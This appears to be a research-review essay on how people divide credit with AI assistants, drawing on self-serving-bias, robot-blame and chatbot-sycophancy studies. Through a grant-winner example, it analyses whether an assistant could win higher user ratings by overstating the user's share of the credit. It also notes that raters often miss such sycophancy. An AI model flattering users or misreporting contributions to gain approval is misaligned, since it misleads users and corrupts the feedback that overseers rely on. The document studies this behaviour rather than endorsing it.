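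Both explanations seem likely to be partly right, in which case what the winner can believe matters. According to Shepperd and colleagues, people need some evidence for taking credit as well as a wish to take it. The assistant saw the drafting, so its opinion could serve as evidence. With the skill reply, the assistant would agree that the winner deserves credit, and might also increase the share of credit they find plausible.

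The winner also has some freedom in deciding what the success depended on. Dunning, Leuenberger and Sherman (1995) mention a survey in which 94% of college professors said they did above-average work. They explain that people overrate themselves when they can choose what counts as being good at something, but show no noticeable bias on clearly defined traits such as punctuality. There is no clear definition of a good grant application, so the winner could decide that the facts about the project were decisive, and an assistant could please them just by agreeing.

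Users with a low opinion of themselves may react differently. Shepperd and colleagues report that such people enjoy flattering feedback like anyone else but have trouble believing it. The reply that credits their skill could please them and still seem false, and it is hard to guess which reaction would determine their rating.

### Strangers, friends and subordinates

How much credit people take also depends on whom they would take it from. Friends in Campbell and colleagues' experiment averaged 5.77 after success and 5.61 after failure, a difference that could be due to chance. Their average after success is equivalent to a credit share of about 0.53, compared with 0.58 for strangers.

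Even brief closeness can reduce the self-serving bias. In *The Self-Serving Bias in Relational Context*, Sedikides, Campbell and colleagues (1998) studied pairs of strangers, some of whom first spent nine minutes telling each other increasingly personal things about themselves. These pairs then shared the credit for success and the blame for failure, while people in pairs that had not become close took credit for success and blamed their partner for failure.

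Politeness is an unlikely reason, because Campbell and colleagues promised the students that their partners would never see the answers. The researchers suggest that friends may expect each other to be fair, or may feel a friend's success as partly their own. The explanation with the most direct support is that people who feel close to a partner think better of them. Sedikides and colleagues found that this favourable impression accounted for at least part of the effect.

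If the same is true of assistants, users who think highly of an assistant's writing would give it more of the credit and find the skill reply harder to believe. Over-crediting would then work best for an assistant that users think less highly of. Whether people form such impressions of a machine, and share credit with it accordingly, is a separate question.

Power seems to have the opposite effect to closeness. *Power increases the self-serving bias in the attribution of collective successes* describes experiments in which people who felt powerful were more inclined than those who felt powerless to credit themselves for successes and blame failures on outside causes. This happened both when the experiments measured how powerful people felt and when they manipulated it. A user is more like an assistant's boss than its friend, because the user gives it instructions and can reject anything it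 produces.

People also claim less credit in front of others. Shepperd and colleagues cite an experiment in which participants claimed more credit for a group's success when they thought their claims would stay private than when they thought the whole group would see them. Modesty may also explain part of the difference between cultures, since Japanese participants showed less bias in public than in private. The skill reply is useful to someone who wants credit but doesn't want to boast, because the assistant makes the claim for them.

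Some research suggests that people in Eastern cultures are more inclined to credit their group, with remarks such as "we really work well together". A user who does this might prefer the division reply, or a warmer version that praises the collaboration without listing anything.

### How a success looks to an onlooker

An assistant that describes a user's success is explaining someone else's result, and people explain their own behaviour differently from other people's. In 1971 the psychologists Edward Jones and Richard Nisbett proposed that people tend to attribute their own actions to the situation and other people's actions to character. For example, a man who trips blames the pavement, while a passer-by thinks he is clumsy. This became a standard finding in psychology.

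When something goes well, the person who did it is more likely than an onlooker to see themselves as the cause. *The Actor-Observer Asymmetry in Attribution* (Malle, 2006), which combined 173 studies, found this pattern for good events and the opposite for bad ones. Overall, actors and onlookers hardly differed, with average effect sizes between −0.016 and 0.095. The result for good events contradicts the actor-observer hypothesis, which would suggest that onlookers give a successful person more credit than the person takes.

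So a neutral account of a success will tend to give users somewhat less credit than they give themselves, even if nobody is being unfair. An assistant trained to match outside raters' judgement could seem a little ungenerous to its users, while training on users' own ratings would reward it for giving them more credit than an onlooker would.

### Rating whoever agrees

In all these experiments, people explained a result and nobody responded. No partner told a student that the high creativity score was all the student's doing, and no researcher then asked the student to rate that partner. The studies record whom people credit, but a developer would also need to know how people rate someone who agrees with them.

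Heine and colleagues came closest, because they also asked participants how competent the researchers seemed. Participants who had received bad news rated the researchers lower than those who had received good news (d = 0.62). Mood probably explains some of this difference, since participants who had received bad news also gave lower ratings to photographs of objects such as a mug and a hanger, but that effect was smaller (d = 0.25).

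People in that study received news about how well they had done, whereas the skill reply is about why. Nobody received neutral news, so it's unclear from the competence ratings whether good news raised them or bad news lowered them. Ratings of the test's validity barely rose after good news and fell sharply after bad, which suggests that the effect came mostly from bad news. If users treat explanations of their successes the same way, the assistant reply would lose more approval than the skill reply would gain.

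## Whether the bias persists when the partner is a machine

People often take credit when they succeed with a machine's help, but less consistently than in research on human partners. In some experiments, participants gave the machine more credit than themselves. Most of the research on machine partners involves older computers, robots or imagined AI systems, and much of it is about blame for failure, so only part of it applies to a grant winner who worked with a language model.

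### Computers, software helpers and robots

In *Are Computers Scapegoats*, Moon and Nass (1998) had 80 people work with a computer and then say who was responsible for the outcome. They varied whether the outcome was good or bad, whether the computer's personality resembled the user's, and how much control the user had. This made eight small groups of about ten people each.

When the outcome was good, people whose computer resembled them gave it more credit and took less themselves than people whose computer did not. When the outcome was bad, they blamed it less and themselves more. Similarity to a computer therefore had much the same effect as friendship did in Campbell and colleagues' experiment. People who had more control attributed both good and bad outcomes more to themselves, but that isn't a self-serving bias, because someone with more control over a result usually is more responsible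 for it.

People may also come to feel close to a computer by talking to it. *Users taking the blame?* (Meyer, Schwede and colleagues, 2023) cites Moon's *Don't Blame the Computer* (2003) among the studies that extend the bias to technology. In Moon's study, the bias depended on self-disclosure, or telling the computer things about oneself.

*An Exploratory Investigation of the Self Serving Biases of Interface Agent Users* (2004) tested current and potential users of Microsoft's interface agents, programs that help people use other software. These users did not always take credit for success or blame the agent for failure. Their explanations varied with the type of support the agent gave, and the bias was stronger with more autonomous agents.

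In *When the robot criticizes you* (2011), a robot controlled by a hidden person taught 63 people a physical movement and then gave their attempt a good, neutral or bad evaluation. People who received a good evaluation took the credit themselves, while those who received a bad one tended to dismiss it and blame the robot. The first group is a little like a grant winner who takes credit for an application that an assistant helped write, except that here the helper also gave the evaluation.

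Meyer and colleagues ran two experiments with service robots in medical settings. The robot communicated a diagnosis in one and recommended a product in the other. Users took more responsibility for successes than for failures, as the self-serving bias predicts. When the robot failed, they blamed the company behind it. A user whose application failed might similarly blame the assistant's developer.

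The same experiments provide some evidence against the lost-credit view, because users who felt more responsible for the outcome were more willing to use the robot again and to stay with the company. Meyer and colleagues argue that feeling responsible gives people a sense of control, which they enjoy. But the users judged their own responsibility, so the result doesn't show how they would react to a robot that told them they deserved the credit.

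### Experiments with little or no bias

In *Do We Blame it on the Machine?*, Jia, Wu and Sundar (2022) sent 31 students on a real treasure hunt with a phone navigation app, which they described as an intelligent teammate. Afterwards, they gave each student a randomly assigned rank of either 1st or 68th out of 74 players.

Winning or losing made no statistically significant difference to how the students explained the result. This is weak evidence against a bias, because an experiment with 31 people can easily miss a moderate effect. Winners did report more personal control than losers, and the difference narrowly missed the usual 0.05 threshold for significance (p = 0.06).

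The questions also measured credit imperfectly. Students rated how much they agreed that they "had control over the game process" and that the app had acted deliberately. A grant winner who approved every change could feel in control of the drafting and still think the assistant's argument won the grant.

The bias did appear among the less sociable students, who felt more in control after winning than after losing. Feeling in control was linked to finding the game more pleasant and satisfying, which fits Meyer and colleagues' result. But these students did not blame the app for losing. They rated its actions as less deliberate after a loss than after a win. Jia and colleagues suggest that losing a treasure hunt may not matter enough for people to need an excuse.

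Participants in a group experiment showed the reverse of a self-serving bias. Two people and a robot worked together on the desert survival problem, and the researchers arranged for each group to succeed at one task and fail at another. Participants gave the robot more credit and less blame than they gave themselves. They also blamed the other person less than themselves, while claiming about as much credit as they gave that person. They seem to have been generous to both partners, so the result may have more to do with modesty in a group than with robots. It may not apply to a user alone with an assistant, since no other person is present.

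People may also divide responsibility differently in everyday work with AI. In *Responsibility Attribution in Human Interactions with Everyday AI Systems*, Brailsford, Vetere and Velloso (2025) asked 321 people about good and bad outcomes of decisions a person and an AI had shared. Some took the point of view of the person involved and others that of an observer. Overall, they were more likely to hold the AI more responsible. Parakh and Feigh (2026), in *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback*, summarise the study as finding that people tended to share responsibility when things went well but to assign it to one party, sometimes the human and sometimes the AI, when things went badly. A user who thinks this way would find the division reply more natural than the skill reply.

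Onlookers can also give AI more credit than blame. In a study reported by PsyPost (2023), people judging a human driver with an AI assistant held the assistant more responsible for good outcomes than for bad ones, but made no such distinction for the driver. A self-serving bias could not have caused this, since the participants weren't driving.

An economic study of teamwork also suggests that people may judge themselves more accurately when they work with a machine. In *New study shows how we distort our beliefs about others for convenience* (2024), Zahra Murad, one of the researchers, said that overconfidence seems less of a problem when employees work with a robot or an AI tool, because they give more weight to feedback on their own performance. One possible reason is that a human teammate's ability is often uncertain, so people can change their opinion of the teammate to protect their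 opinion of themselves.

### Accepting the blame for an AI team's mistakes

Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, found that people accept more responsibility for a bad outcome when their teammate is an AI than when it is a person. If people were always self-serving, we would expect them to blame the AI more, because blaming it offends nobody.

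In four online studies, 1,801 people read about a two-member team that processed bank loans and made a serious or minor mistake. The second member was either a colleague or an AI system, and nothing in the story showed which member had caused the mistake. Participants then rated from 0 to 100 how responsible they, or the human employee they were reading about, had been.

| Mistake | Person judged | Score with a human teammate | Score with an AI teammate | Difference |
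|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discriminatory lending (study 1) | Participant | 40.81 | 47.81 | +7.00 |
| Falsified financial information (study 2) | Employee | 51.42 | 64.59 or 65.59 | +13.17 or +14.17 |
| Wrong file numbers (study 2) | Employee | 53.83 | 64.96 | +11.13 |
| Loans that clients could not afford (study 3) | Participant | 48.49 | 58.85 | +10.36 |
| Discriminatory lending (study 4) | Employee | 55.08 | 64.10 | +9.02 |
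| Discriminatory lending (study 4) | Participant | 45.30 | 55.64 | +10.34 |

The paper gives two figures for the falsified information case. The lower one is probably correct, because averaging it with the result for wrong file numbers gives 12.15, the combined effect the paper reports.

Nyilasy and colleagues attribute the difference to perceived autonomy, meaning how free each teammate seems to choose its own actions. People think of an AI as working within instructions and limits set by humans. The human teammate seems better able to question or overrule a decision, and so more responsible for letting the mistake through.

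The second study tested this explanation. When the teammate was an AI, participants rated the human's relative autonomy 17.62 points higher. Each extra point of autonomy went with about 0.30 extra points of responsibility, so perceived autonomy could account for roughly 5.3 points (17.62 × 0.30) of the total effect of 12.15, or a little under half. Participants rated autonomy after assigning responsibility, so some may have chosen autonomy ratings that justified their earlier answers.

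Two other explanations had less support. People might take responsibility because AI threatens their sense of worth at work, but participants did not feel more threatened with an AI teammate. People might also think an AI lacks the kind of mind that can be responsible. Participants did see less of a mind in the AI, but this did not explain how they assigned responsibility.

The studies compare AI teammates with human ones rather than success with failure, so people could accept more blame alongside an AI and still excuse themselves. In the fourth study, participants with an AI teammate gave themselves 8.46 points less responsibility than they gave an employee in the same position. With a human teammate, the gap was 9.78 points. Participants therefore excused themselves about as much with an AI as with a person.

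This helps reconcile the studies with Dong and Bocian (2023). *Responsibility gaps and self-interest bias* found that people hold AI morally responsible for their own wrongdoing but not for other people's. An AI can be a useful excuse for the person involved even if people generally expect the human to answer for the wrongdoing.

All the teams in Nyilasy and colleagues' studies had failed, but the autonomy explanation isn't specific to failure. If the human is more responsible because only the human was free to choose, the human should also get more of the credit for a success. Moon and Nass's result for control supports this, because it held for good outcomes as well as bad ones. A grant winner who thinks of the assistant as a tool could then find the skill reply more plausible than if a colleague had proposed the same argument.

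### Studies with language-model assistants

The closest test with a present-day assistant is Ren (2026), *College students' metacognitive awareness of generative-AI reliance*. In it, 342 Chinese undergraduates answered questions that required reasoning or judging information. One group worked alone. The other two could consult ChatGPT after giving an initial answer, with up to three exchanges per question. One of these two groups also did a short exercise reflecting on the advice before giving a final answer. All the students then learned how they had done and rated what was responsible for their results.

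Students who used ChatGPT without the reflection exercise scored 0.42 on an index of self-serving attribution, compared with 0.21 for those who did the exercise first. The exercise also made students better at recognising how much ChatGPT had influenced them. A score for how well their perception of this influence matched their behaviour rose from 0.41 to 0.59. Students accepted 62.4% of ChatGPT's incorrect advice without the exercise and 39.7% with it.

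So the bias can occur with a current assistant on a real task, and a brief prompt to think about the assistant's influence can reduce it. The division reply might have a similar effect because it reminds the user what the assistant did, although it would come after the success, not before. The experiment doesn't show whether people are more self-serving with ChatGPT than with a human partner, because no students worked with a human partner. It also used a single index, which doesn't separate taking credit for right answers from blaming ChatGPT for wrong ones.

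Du, Lins and colleagues (2024), in *My Fault, Not AI's Fault*, compared successes and failures among 466 people using generative AI in a work setting. In both cases, people held themselves mainly accountable and others partly accountable. Their answers after success fit the flattery view, since someone who already feels mainly accountable should find it easy to believe that their skill was decisive. But being accountable for work is different from deserving credit for it, since an employee who submits a report has to answer for it even if an AI wrote every word.

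Beginners may blame themselves even when the model is at fault. In *Why and When LLM-Based Assistants Can Go Wrong* (2024), people used a language model to get help with unfamiliar software, and it sometimes told them to use options that did not exist. When participants couldn't find these options, they thought the problem was their own lack of ability. They didn't know the software well enough to recognise that the model had invented the options. Someone who knows little about grant writing could also fail to recognise that an assistant's argument was unusually good.

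People also describe their own use of AI more favourably than other people's. Workplace Insight's *People think GenAI is perfectly fine in their own work* reports that people tend to say they use it for inspiration but others use it to outsource a task. The researchers saw a similar bias in estimates of how much the person and ChatGPT had each contributed. A grant winner who remembers the assistant's central argument as inspiration would readily accept being told "it came down to your skill". This bias doesn't depend on success, so the winner could already have it before hearing about the award.

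The table compares the studies that bear most directly on the grant winner's case.

| Study | People | Task | Outcomes | Machine | Main difference from the grant case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moon and Nass | 80 | Real | Good and bad | 1990s computer | Much less capable partner |
| *When the robot criticizes you* | 63 | Real | Good, neutral and bad | Robot with a hidden operator | The robot judged the result |
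| Jia and colleagues | 31 | Real | Win and loss | Phone app | Measured control, not credit |
| Nyilasy and colleagues | 1,801 | Imagined | Bad only | Unspecified AI system | No successes |
| Du and colleagues | 466 | Work scenarios | Success and failure | Generative AI | Measured accountability, not credit |
| Ren | 342 | Real | Right and wrong answers | ChatGPT | Short questions with known answers |

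Ren's study fits the grant winner's case best, but its students had written down their own answers before consulting ChatGPT, so they could see exactly what had changed. After weeks of shared drafting, people find it much harder to tell which ideas were their own, and that probably leaves more room for self-serving explanations.

### Assistants that feel familiar

Moon and Nass's results suggest that people share more credit with a computer that resembles them. An assistant might also get more of the credit if it adopts a user's tone or if the user tells it about their worries.

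Meyer and colleagues found that users took more responsibility for the outcome when a robot was designed to seem warm and friendly than when it was designed to seem competent. They had predicted this because they thought people would expect less of a warm robot and so assume that their own efforts mattered more.

These findings are compatible if familiarity affects how people assign credit mainly by changing their opinion of the machine, as closeness seems to do with human partners. A similar personality may improve a user's opinion of a computer, while friendliness alone may make a robot seem less able. Users could then find the skill reply easier to believe from an assistant that is merely friendly.

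Personalisation could also make an assistant's work feel like the user's own. In research on credit for useful text, onlookers generally gave more credit to people who had used a personalised language model than to those who had used a standard one. If users judge themselves the same way, a grant winner whose assistant had learned from their earlier applications might claim more credit for the success, even if the assistant had contributed more.

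### Assistants that act on their own

An assistant that plans and completes long tasks leaves the user with less control, and Moon and Nass's result suggests that the user will therefore take less credit. *The New Social Image*, a study in which 50 people judged imagined workplaces, similarly found that highly competent and proactive AI can weaken people's sense that the work is theirs.

In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) varied how much an AI decided for itself. Participants read about an AI that made money by hacking bank accounts, then rated from 0 to 100 how much the user and the AI had each caused the losses.

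| Who decided what | User | AI |
|---|---|---|
| The user chose the goal and told the AI to hack accounts | 82.0 | 62.2 |
| The user asked for money and the AI chose to hack accounts | 50.9 | 79.5 |
| The AI chose both the goal and the hacking | 48.0 | 78.1 |

The big change came when the AI chose the method, and letting it choose the goal as well made no significant difference. The grant is most like the middle row, because the user wanted to win and the assistant came up with the argument. An onlooker who judged successes in the same way would give the assistant more credit than the user. However, people tend to see rule-breaking as a cause, so proposing a good argument, which breaks no rule, may stand out less than hacking does.

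Greater autonomy also makes an AI easier to blame. Fortune (2026) describes a study in which the consulting firm BCG gave more than 1,200 professionals a document with several errors. The researchers told some that the document came from an AI tool and others that it came from a named AI "employee". People in the AI employee group found fewer errors and tended to blame the AI rather than themselves for a mistake. Nyilasy and colleagues likewise suggest that their effect might reverse if people thought an AI had broad authority to act.

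This may explain why the bias grew with autonomy in the study of Microsoft's software helpers, even though people seem to take less credit from autonomous machines. As an invented example, suppose the user of a simple tool claims 0.8 of the responsibility after a success and 0.7 after a failure. With an autonomous agent, the same user claims 0.6 and 0.3. The gap grows from 0.1 to 0.3, so the bias is stronger, even though the user takes less credit for success.

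The fall from 0.8 to 0.6 matters more than the wider gap for an assistant that congratulates people. In the earlier model of ratings, users would become suspicious at a lower share of credit, and the skill reply would lose more points. The share that the record supports would probably fall too, because the agent did more of the work. A reply that maximises ratings could therefore give users less credit than before but still overstate their share by as much.

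Users can only adjust their claims in this way if they can tell what the assistant contributed, and delay makes that harder. Parakh and Feigh had 26 people play a naval strategy game in which the result depended on a series of decisions, with one AI adviser for attack and another for defence. After a poor game, players often changed decisions that had little to do with the problem, and tended to blame one of the advisers. Parakh and Feigh inferred this from the players' later moves, using an imperfect standard for which moves were right, so the evidence is only suggestive. A grant winner may have to think back over months of edits, and a confident reply about who deserves the credit could be more persuasive if they don't remember those edits clearly.

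## What an assistant gains and loses by giving credit away

A user who believes their own skill won the grant won't necessarily rate the assistant higher for saying so. Researchers have studied how people rate firms, computers, robots and language models after doing part of the work themselves, hearing praise, seeing a machine accept blame for a failure, or having a chatbot take their side. None of these studies had a machine tell people that a shared success was their own doing, so what follows about a reply that credits the user's skill is inference.

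### Customers who did part of the work

The best evidence of a loss comes from Bendapudi and Leone, who tested their argument that customers take credit from companies. They had 124 American students read six stories about a customer named Pat buying things such as a bookshelf, a poster frame and a lawyer's help in recovering a deposit. In one version of each story the firm did all the work, and in the other Pat did some of it. For example, the store either assembled the bookshelf or sent Pat the parts.

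The result was better than, worse than or about the same as Pat expected, always for a reason unrelated to who had done the work. The bookshelf was always well assembled, but it could be sturdier or less sturdy than Pat had expected. The students then imagined being Pat and rated their satisfaction with the firm from 1 to 9.

In a second study, 135 students read the same stories, except that the firm let Pat choose whether to do the work. The table shows how Pat's participation changed satisfaction with the firm.

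| Result | Pat had no choice | Pat chose |
|---|---|---|
| Better than expected | Lower in all six stories | Lower in five of six |
| As expected | Lower in two of six | Lower in two of six |
| Worse than expected | No difference in any story | Higher in four of six |

The results for better-than-expected purchases support Bendapudi and Leone's argument. The two researchers also conclude that customers who had no choice about taking part blame the firm for a bad result, while those who chose to take part accept some of the blame. People usually choose to work with an assistant, so the second study is closer to the grant winner's case.

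The students did not say who they thought was responsible, so this explanation is an inference. Pat might also have been annoyed at having to assemble a bookshelf, which may explain part of the loss in satisfaction, but probably not all of it. A chore should lower satisfaction whatever the result, but when the result was as expected, it did so in only two of the six stories.

A bigger limitation for our purposes is that the firm never commented on who deserved the credit. We don't know whether Pat would have been less satisfied if the store had said "you built that beautifully", or more satisfied because it was a nice thing to say. The grant winner did part of the work whichever reply the assistant gives, so any loss of this kind may have happened before the reply. The skill reply would add to the loss only by persuading the user to claim a larger share of the credit.

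The second study gives some reason to expect the latter. Students' satisfaction with the process predicted their satisfaction with the firm more strongly when Pat had chosen to take part. The difference was large for the poster frame (standardised coefficient 0.52 with participation, 0.28 without) and negligible for the weight-loss plan. A congratulatory reply is part of the process of working with an assistant, so users who did a lot of the work themselves might give it more weight.

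Feeling responsible had no such drawback in Meyer and colleagues' experiments with service robots, perhaps because Pat's share of the work was mostly a chore.

### Praise from a computer

People can like a computer for praising them even when they know the praise means nothing. *Sycophantic Praise* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2026) cites a 1997 experiment by B. J. Fogg and Clifford Nass as evidence. In the experiment, 41 people worked on a task with a computer that gave them either praise or neutral feedback. Some of the people who were praised thought the praise was sincere, while others knew it was unrelated to their performance. Both groups rated the computer more favourably than the neutral-feedback group did, and both thought they had done better.

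This evidence is more useful than most on flattery because it includes neutral feedback, which shows that praise raised ratings and not just that criticism lowered them. It also casts doubt on the idea that suspicion limits how much credit an assistant can benefit from giving. If people enjoy praise they know to be empty, a grant winner who realises that the assistant habitually credits users' skill might still reward it for doing so.

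However, the experiment was small, and in 1997 a compliment from a computer was a novelty. People who hear compliments from chatbots every day may respond less to them. The computer also praised people's work without saying why it had succeeded.

According to Vennemeyer and colleagues, research suggests that people generally don't think an AI has a strategic reason for praising them, which removes one of the usual grounds for suspicion. But praise can also imply low expectations. They give the example of praising someone for adding five and five, which may be appropriate for a child but would be odd for a mathematics professor. An experienced fundraiser who won a routine grant might similarly find the skill reply patronising, even if it were true.

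### Robots that accept the blame

An assistant is being modest when it gives away credit for a success or accepts blame for a failure. Research on robots has concentrated on blame.

In *I think you are doing a bad job!*, van der Hoorn, Neerincx and de Graaf (2021) had 60 students play a game with Pepper, a humanoid robot whose answers a hidden experimenter controlled. The student and the robot took turns counting objects in pictures. Afterwards, a screen showed their team in sixth place, with individual scores that made either the student or the robot look like the weaker player. Pepper then blamed either itself or the student. The student could tell from the scores whether Pepper was right.

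The table compares students who heard Pepper blame itself with students it blamed. The third column shows how much of the variation in each measure depended on whom Pepper blamed.

| Measure | When Pepper blamed itself | Variation explained | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friendliness | Higher | 26% | under 0.001 |
| Social trust (whether Pepper seemed trustworthy) | Higher | 14% | 0.005 |
| Willingness to work with Pepper again | Higher | 11% | 0.012 |
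| Accepting Pepper's answers in a second round | No significant difference | 6% | 0.068 |
| Performance trust (whether Pepper seemed reliable) | No significant difference | 4% | 0.135 |

Whether the blame was correct made no significant difference to any of these measures. Pepper seemed friendliest when it wrongly blamed itself, although this narrowly missed significance (p = 0.056). So the students did not penalise Pepper for a modest but false statement, even though they could see the true scores. If users treat credit the same way, an assistant could understate its part in a success without losing approval, and people who hold the fair-credit view could not rely on ratings to correct it.

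Pepper always blamed either itself or the student, so we can't tell whether blaming itself gained approval or blaming the student lost approval. The students' behaviour suggests that being blamed mattered more. Almost all the students Pepper blamed were indignant. When it blamed itself, a few said things like "aww", but most seemed to ignore the remark.

Van der Hoorn and colleagues also write that people like a robot more when it credits its human partner for success and takes the blame for failure. That would be close to direct evidence for the flattery view, but the two experiments they cite seem to support only the part about blame:

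- Groom, Chen and colleagues (2010), in *Critic, compatriot, or chump?*, had people teach a robot their preferences. The robot performed poorly, then blamed the person, itself or the team. People reacted strongly against the robot that blamed them and preferred the one that blamed itself to both of the others.
- Kaniarasu and Steinfeld (2014), in *Effects of blame on trust in human robot interaction*, compared the same three kinds of blame after an error and found that the choice affected trust.

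Neither abstract mentions a condition in which the robot succeeded and gave someone credit. The claim about credit may be an extrapolation from blame, so treating it as a finding would be risky.

The team condition in Groom and colleagues' experiment resembles the division reply. People liked a robot that shared the blame with them less than one that took all of it, so they might also like an assistant that shares the credit less than one that gives them all of it. But the preference for the skill reply over the division reply is likely to be weaker, if it exists at all, because an assistant that shares the credit is still complimenting the user, whereas a robot that shares the blame is criticising them.

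### Modest or merely neutral

To separate the benefit of modesty from the harm of accusing the user, an experiment needs a version in which the machine blames nobody. Nass (2009), in *The Social Psychology of Handheld Devices*, describes such an experiment, in which people shopped on Amazon through a telephone system that often misheard them. After an error, the system blamed itself, the user or nobody.

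Nass concluded that designers who want people to like a system should make it modest or neutral. If neutral wording does about as well as modesty, most of modesty's advantage comes from not accusing the user. He presented the results as charts without exact figures or the number of participants, so it isn't clear how close the modest and neutral versions were.

Other research fits this pattern. When a robot taught people a physical movement, they responded well to the robot after a good or neutral evaluation but strongly disliked it after a bad one. Bad news also had the larger effect in Heine and colleagues' study.

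A neutral reply to the grant winner would be "Congratulations on the grant", with no explanation of why they won. If credit works like blame, this reply might be rated nearly as high as one that credits the user's skill. A reply that credits the assistant would do worst because it takes away credit the user has probably already claimed. The evidence is mixed, though, since Fogg and Nass found that praise was better than neutral feedback.

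Nass also describes an attempt to improve the reputation of Microsoft's animated paperclip, a software helper that many people disliked. When users said its answer hadn't helped, the new version suggested complaining to Microsoft about the help system and urged them to be more blunt. People called the paperclip "awesome" and felt it was on their side, but they were furious with Microsoft. The answers hadn't improved, so users were rewarding the paperclip for siding with them. The example is extreme, but it shows that people's opinion of a helper can differ from their opinion of its maker.

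### Whether modesty makes an assistant seem less capable

On the lost-credit view, a modest assistant will seem less competent, and Nass found some evidence for this. He advised designers to make a system arrogant if they want it to seem intelligent, comparing it to critics, whom people find unpleasant but clever. He also noted that people tend to believe modesty as well as like it, which is a disadvantage for an assistant that understates what it did.

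*Does human-robot trust need reciprocity?* (2021) describes an experiment by Zonca and colleagues in which a person and a humanoid robot each made judgements about what they saw and indicated how much they trusted the other's answers. The robot was extremely accurate, and participants could see its answers. But when it showed high trust in them, they did not learn from it, because its trust made it seem incompetent.

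This suggests that deferring to a user can damage an assistant's reputation even when its good work is visible. But a robot that trusts a less accurate partner is making a mistake during the task, which could worsen the result. The skill reply comes after the award, when it can no longer affect the application, so a user could see it as good manners rather than poor judgement.

Van der Hoorn and colleagues found no such loss when Pepper blamed itself. They suggest this was because the students already thought highly of its abilities. Some students said afterwards that they had assumed it had sensors for counting objects. A user who has watched an assistant rewrite two sections of an application also has good evidence of what it can do. Modesty would probably hurt an assistant more if it were unfamiliar or if the user couldn't see its work.

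Seeming less competent hurts some ratings more than others. *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model interactions* (2026) reports an experiment that varied a language model's competence and warmth across three levels. Competence mainly affected how useful the model seemed, while warmth made people feel closer to it. The table shows the effects on perceived usefulness.

| Change | Effect of competence | Effect of warmth |
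|---|---|---|
| From minimal to medium | +2.56 | +0.67 |
| From minimal to maximal | +3.02 | +0.53 |

Competence mattered much more than warmth overall, but most of its effect came from the rise to medium. Raising it from medium to maximal added only 0.45 points, so an assistant that is already very capable should lose little by seeming slightly less so. The warmest version also seemed no more useful than the moderately warm one. If the grant winner rates usefulness, the skill reply may therefore neither raise nor lower the rating much. It could help more if the rating reflects how close they feel to the assistant.

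### Language models that take the user's side

Cheng and colleagues studied participants discussing interpersonal conflicts and found that taking the user's side improved other measures as well as ratings of quality. The next table shows the difference between the sycophantic and non-sycophantic models in each of their experiments.

| Rating | Imagined conflict | Own conflict, live chat |
|---|---|---|
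| Performance trust (the model is capable and reliable) | +6% | +8% |
| Moral trust (the model has integrity) | +6% | +9% |
| Willingness to use it again for similar questions | +13% | +13% |

The increase in performance trust shows that a model can please people and seem more capable at the same time. But this model gave no credit away, because telling someone they were right in a quarrel, unlike the skill reply, does not diminish the model's own work. The experiments are therefore good evidence that affirmation has benefits, but they cannot show what an assistant loses by being modest.

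Participants also didn't seem to notice the sycophancy, since they described the sycophantic model as objective or fair about as often as the other one. Someone who wants to believe the skill reply might also take it for an impartial assessment.

The comparison probably exaggerates how much flattery adds to an ordinary reply. In the live experiment, the researchers instructed the non-sycophantic model to treat the user's actions as unreasonable and morally unacceptable, so some of the difference must reflect how people feel about a chatbot that condemns them. We can't tell how a neutral chatbot would have done.

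In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) had 200 people discuss three policy questions, such as whether a four-day working week should become standard, with one of four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. One was the ordinary model with no special instructions. Another was told to be objective, judging claims on their merits while remaining respectful. The other two were told to be mildly or strongly sycophantic.

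On five-point scales, people rated the objective version 0.71 to 0.81 points lower than the other three for respect and 0.47 to 0.64 points lower for satisfaction. They also trusted it about half a point less than the ordinary version. Neither sycophantic version scored significantly higher than the ordinary one on any of these ratings.

Reducing sycophancy lowered approval, but the study detected no gain from increasing it. One reason may be that the ordinary model was already quite sycophantic. In one test it agreed with the user's stated view 72% of the time, compared with about half the time for a neutral model. Its average satisfaction score was also already 4.41 out of 5, which left little room for improvement. With roughly 50 people per version, the study could easily have missed a gain of 0.2 points.

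The objective version's lower ratings do not seem to reflect worse help. In a separate study, Naveed and Fain had 198 people revise emails with feedback from one of the same four versions, and the quality of the revised emails did not differ significantly. However, the instructions changed the model's tone as well as how much it agreed, so people may have disliked a colder tone rather than the disagreement. A division reply that sounds like an audit could get lower ratings for the same reason, while a warm one might not.

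Flattery can also change how users see themselves. Naveed and Fain cite research by Rathje and colleagues in which sycophantic political conversations made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain. People enjoyed these chatbots, and talking to them inflated their ratings of their own qualities. If the skill reply also inflates self-ratings, a user who receives it after one success may claim more of the credit for the next, and so find another compliment more plausible.

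An assistant can also seem too friendly and agreeable. In an experiment with 224 people, Sun and Wang found that agreeing with the user made a friendly, complimentary chatbot seem less authentic and earn less trust. Agreement had the opposite effect in a less friendly chatbot. This suggests that the skill reply should work best for an assistant that is usually matter-of-fact. If an assistant praises everything, the reply might make the user doubt its earlier compliments too.

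### Success raises ratings by itself

A user who has just won a grant may give the assistant a high rating whatever it says. *The role of successful human-robot interaction on trust* (Bender, El Faramawy et al., 2021), a small study of 15 people, found that successfully carrying a table with a robot increased their trust in it. That is reasonable if the robot helped, but people also seem to give machines better ratings for successes that resulted from the people's own decisions.

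*My Actions Speak Louder Than Your Words* (Gurney, Pynadath and Wang, 2023) analyses two experiments in which people searched dangerous buildings in a simulation. A robot entered each building first and advised them whether to wear protective gear. The researchers had scripted the robot's advice, including its mistakes. Among people who had the same version of the robot and followed its advice equally often, any difference in success came from their choices about when to trust it.

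People who made more correct choices rated the robot as more benevolent, meaning that it cared more about their welfare. Each additional correct choice went with a rating 0.126 points higher on a seven-point scale in the first experiment and 0.100 points higher in the second. Someone who got five more buildings right would rate the same robot about half a point higher on benevolence. The results for ability and integrity were weaker and less consistent, and only 78 people in the first experiment answered all the questions about ability.

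These are correlations, so people who chose well may have differed in other ways from those who didn't. Gurney and colleagues think one of the most likely explanations is that people who feel good about how a task went let that mood affect their opinion of the robot.

This seems to contradict Bendapudi and Leone, who found that customers were less satisfied with a firm when they had helped to produce a good result. But Bendapudi and Leone compared people who got the same result after doing different amounts of work, while Gurney and colleagues compared people who got different results. Both findings could hold for the grant winner, who may feel generous towards the assistant because of the award, but less generous than if it had written the whole application.

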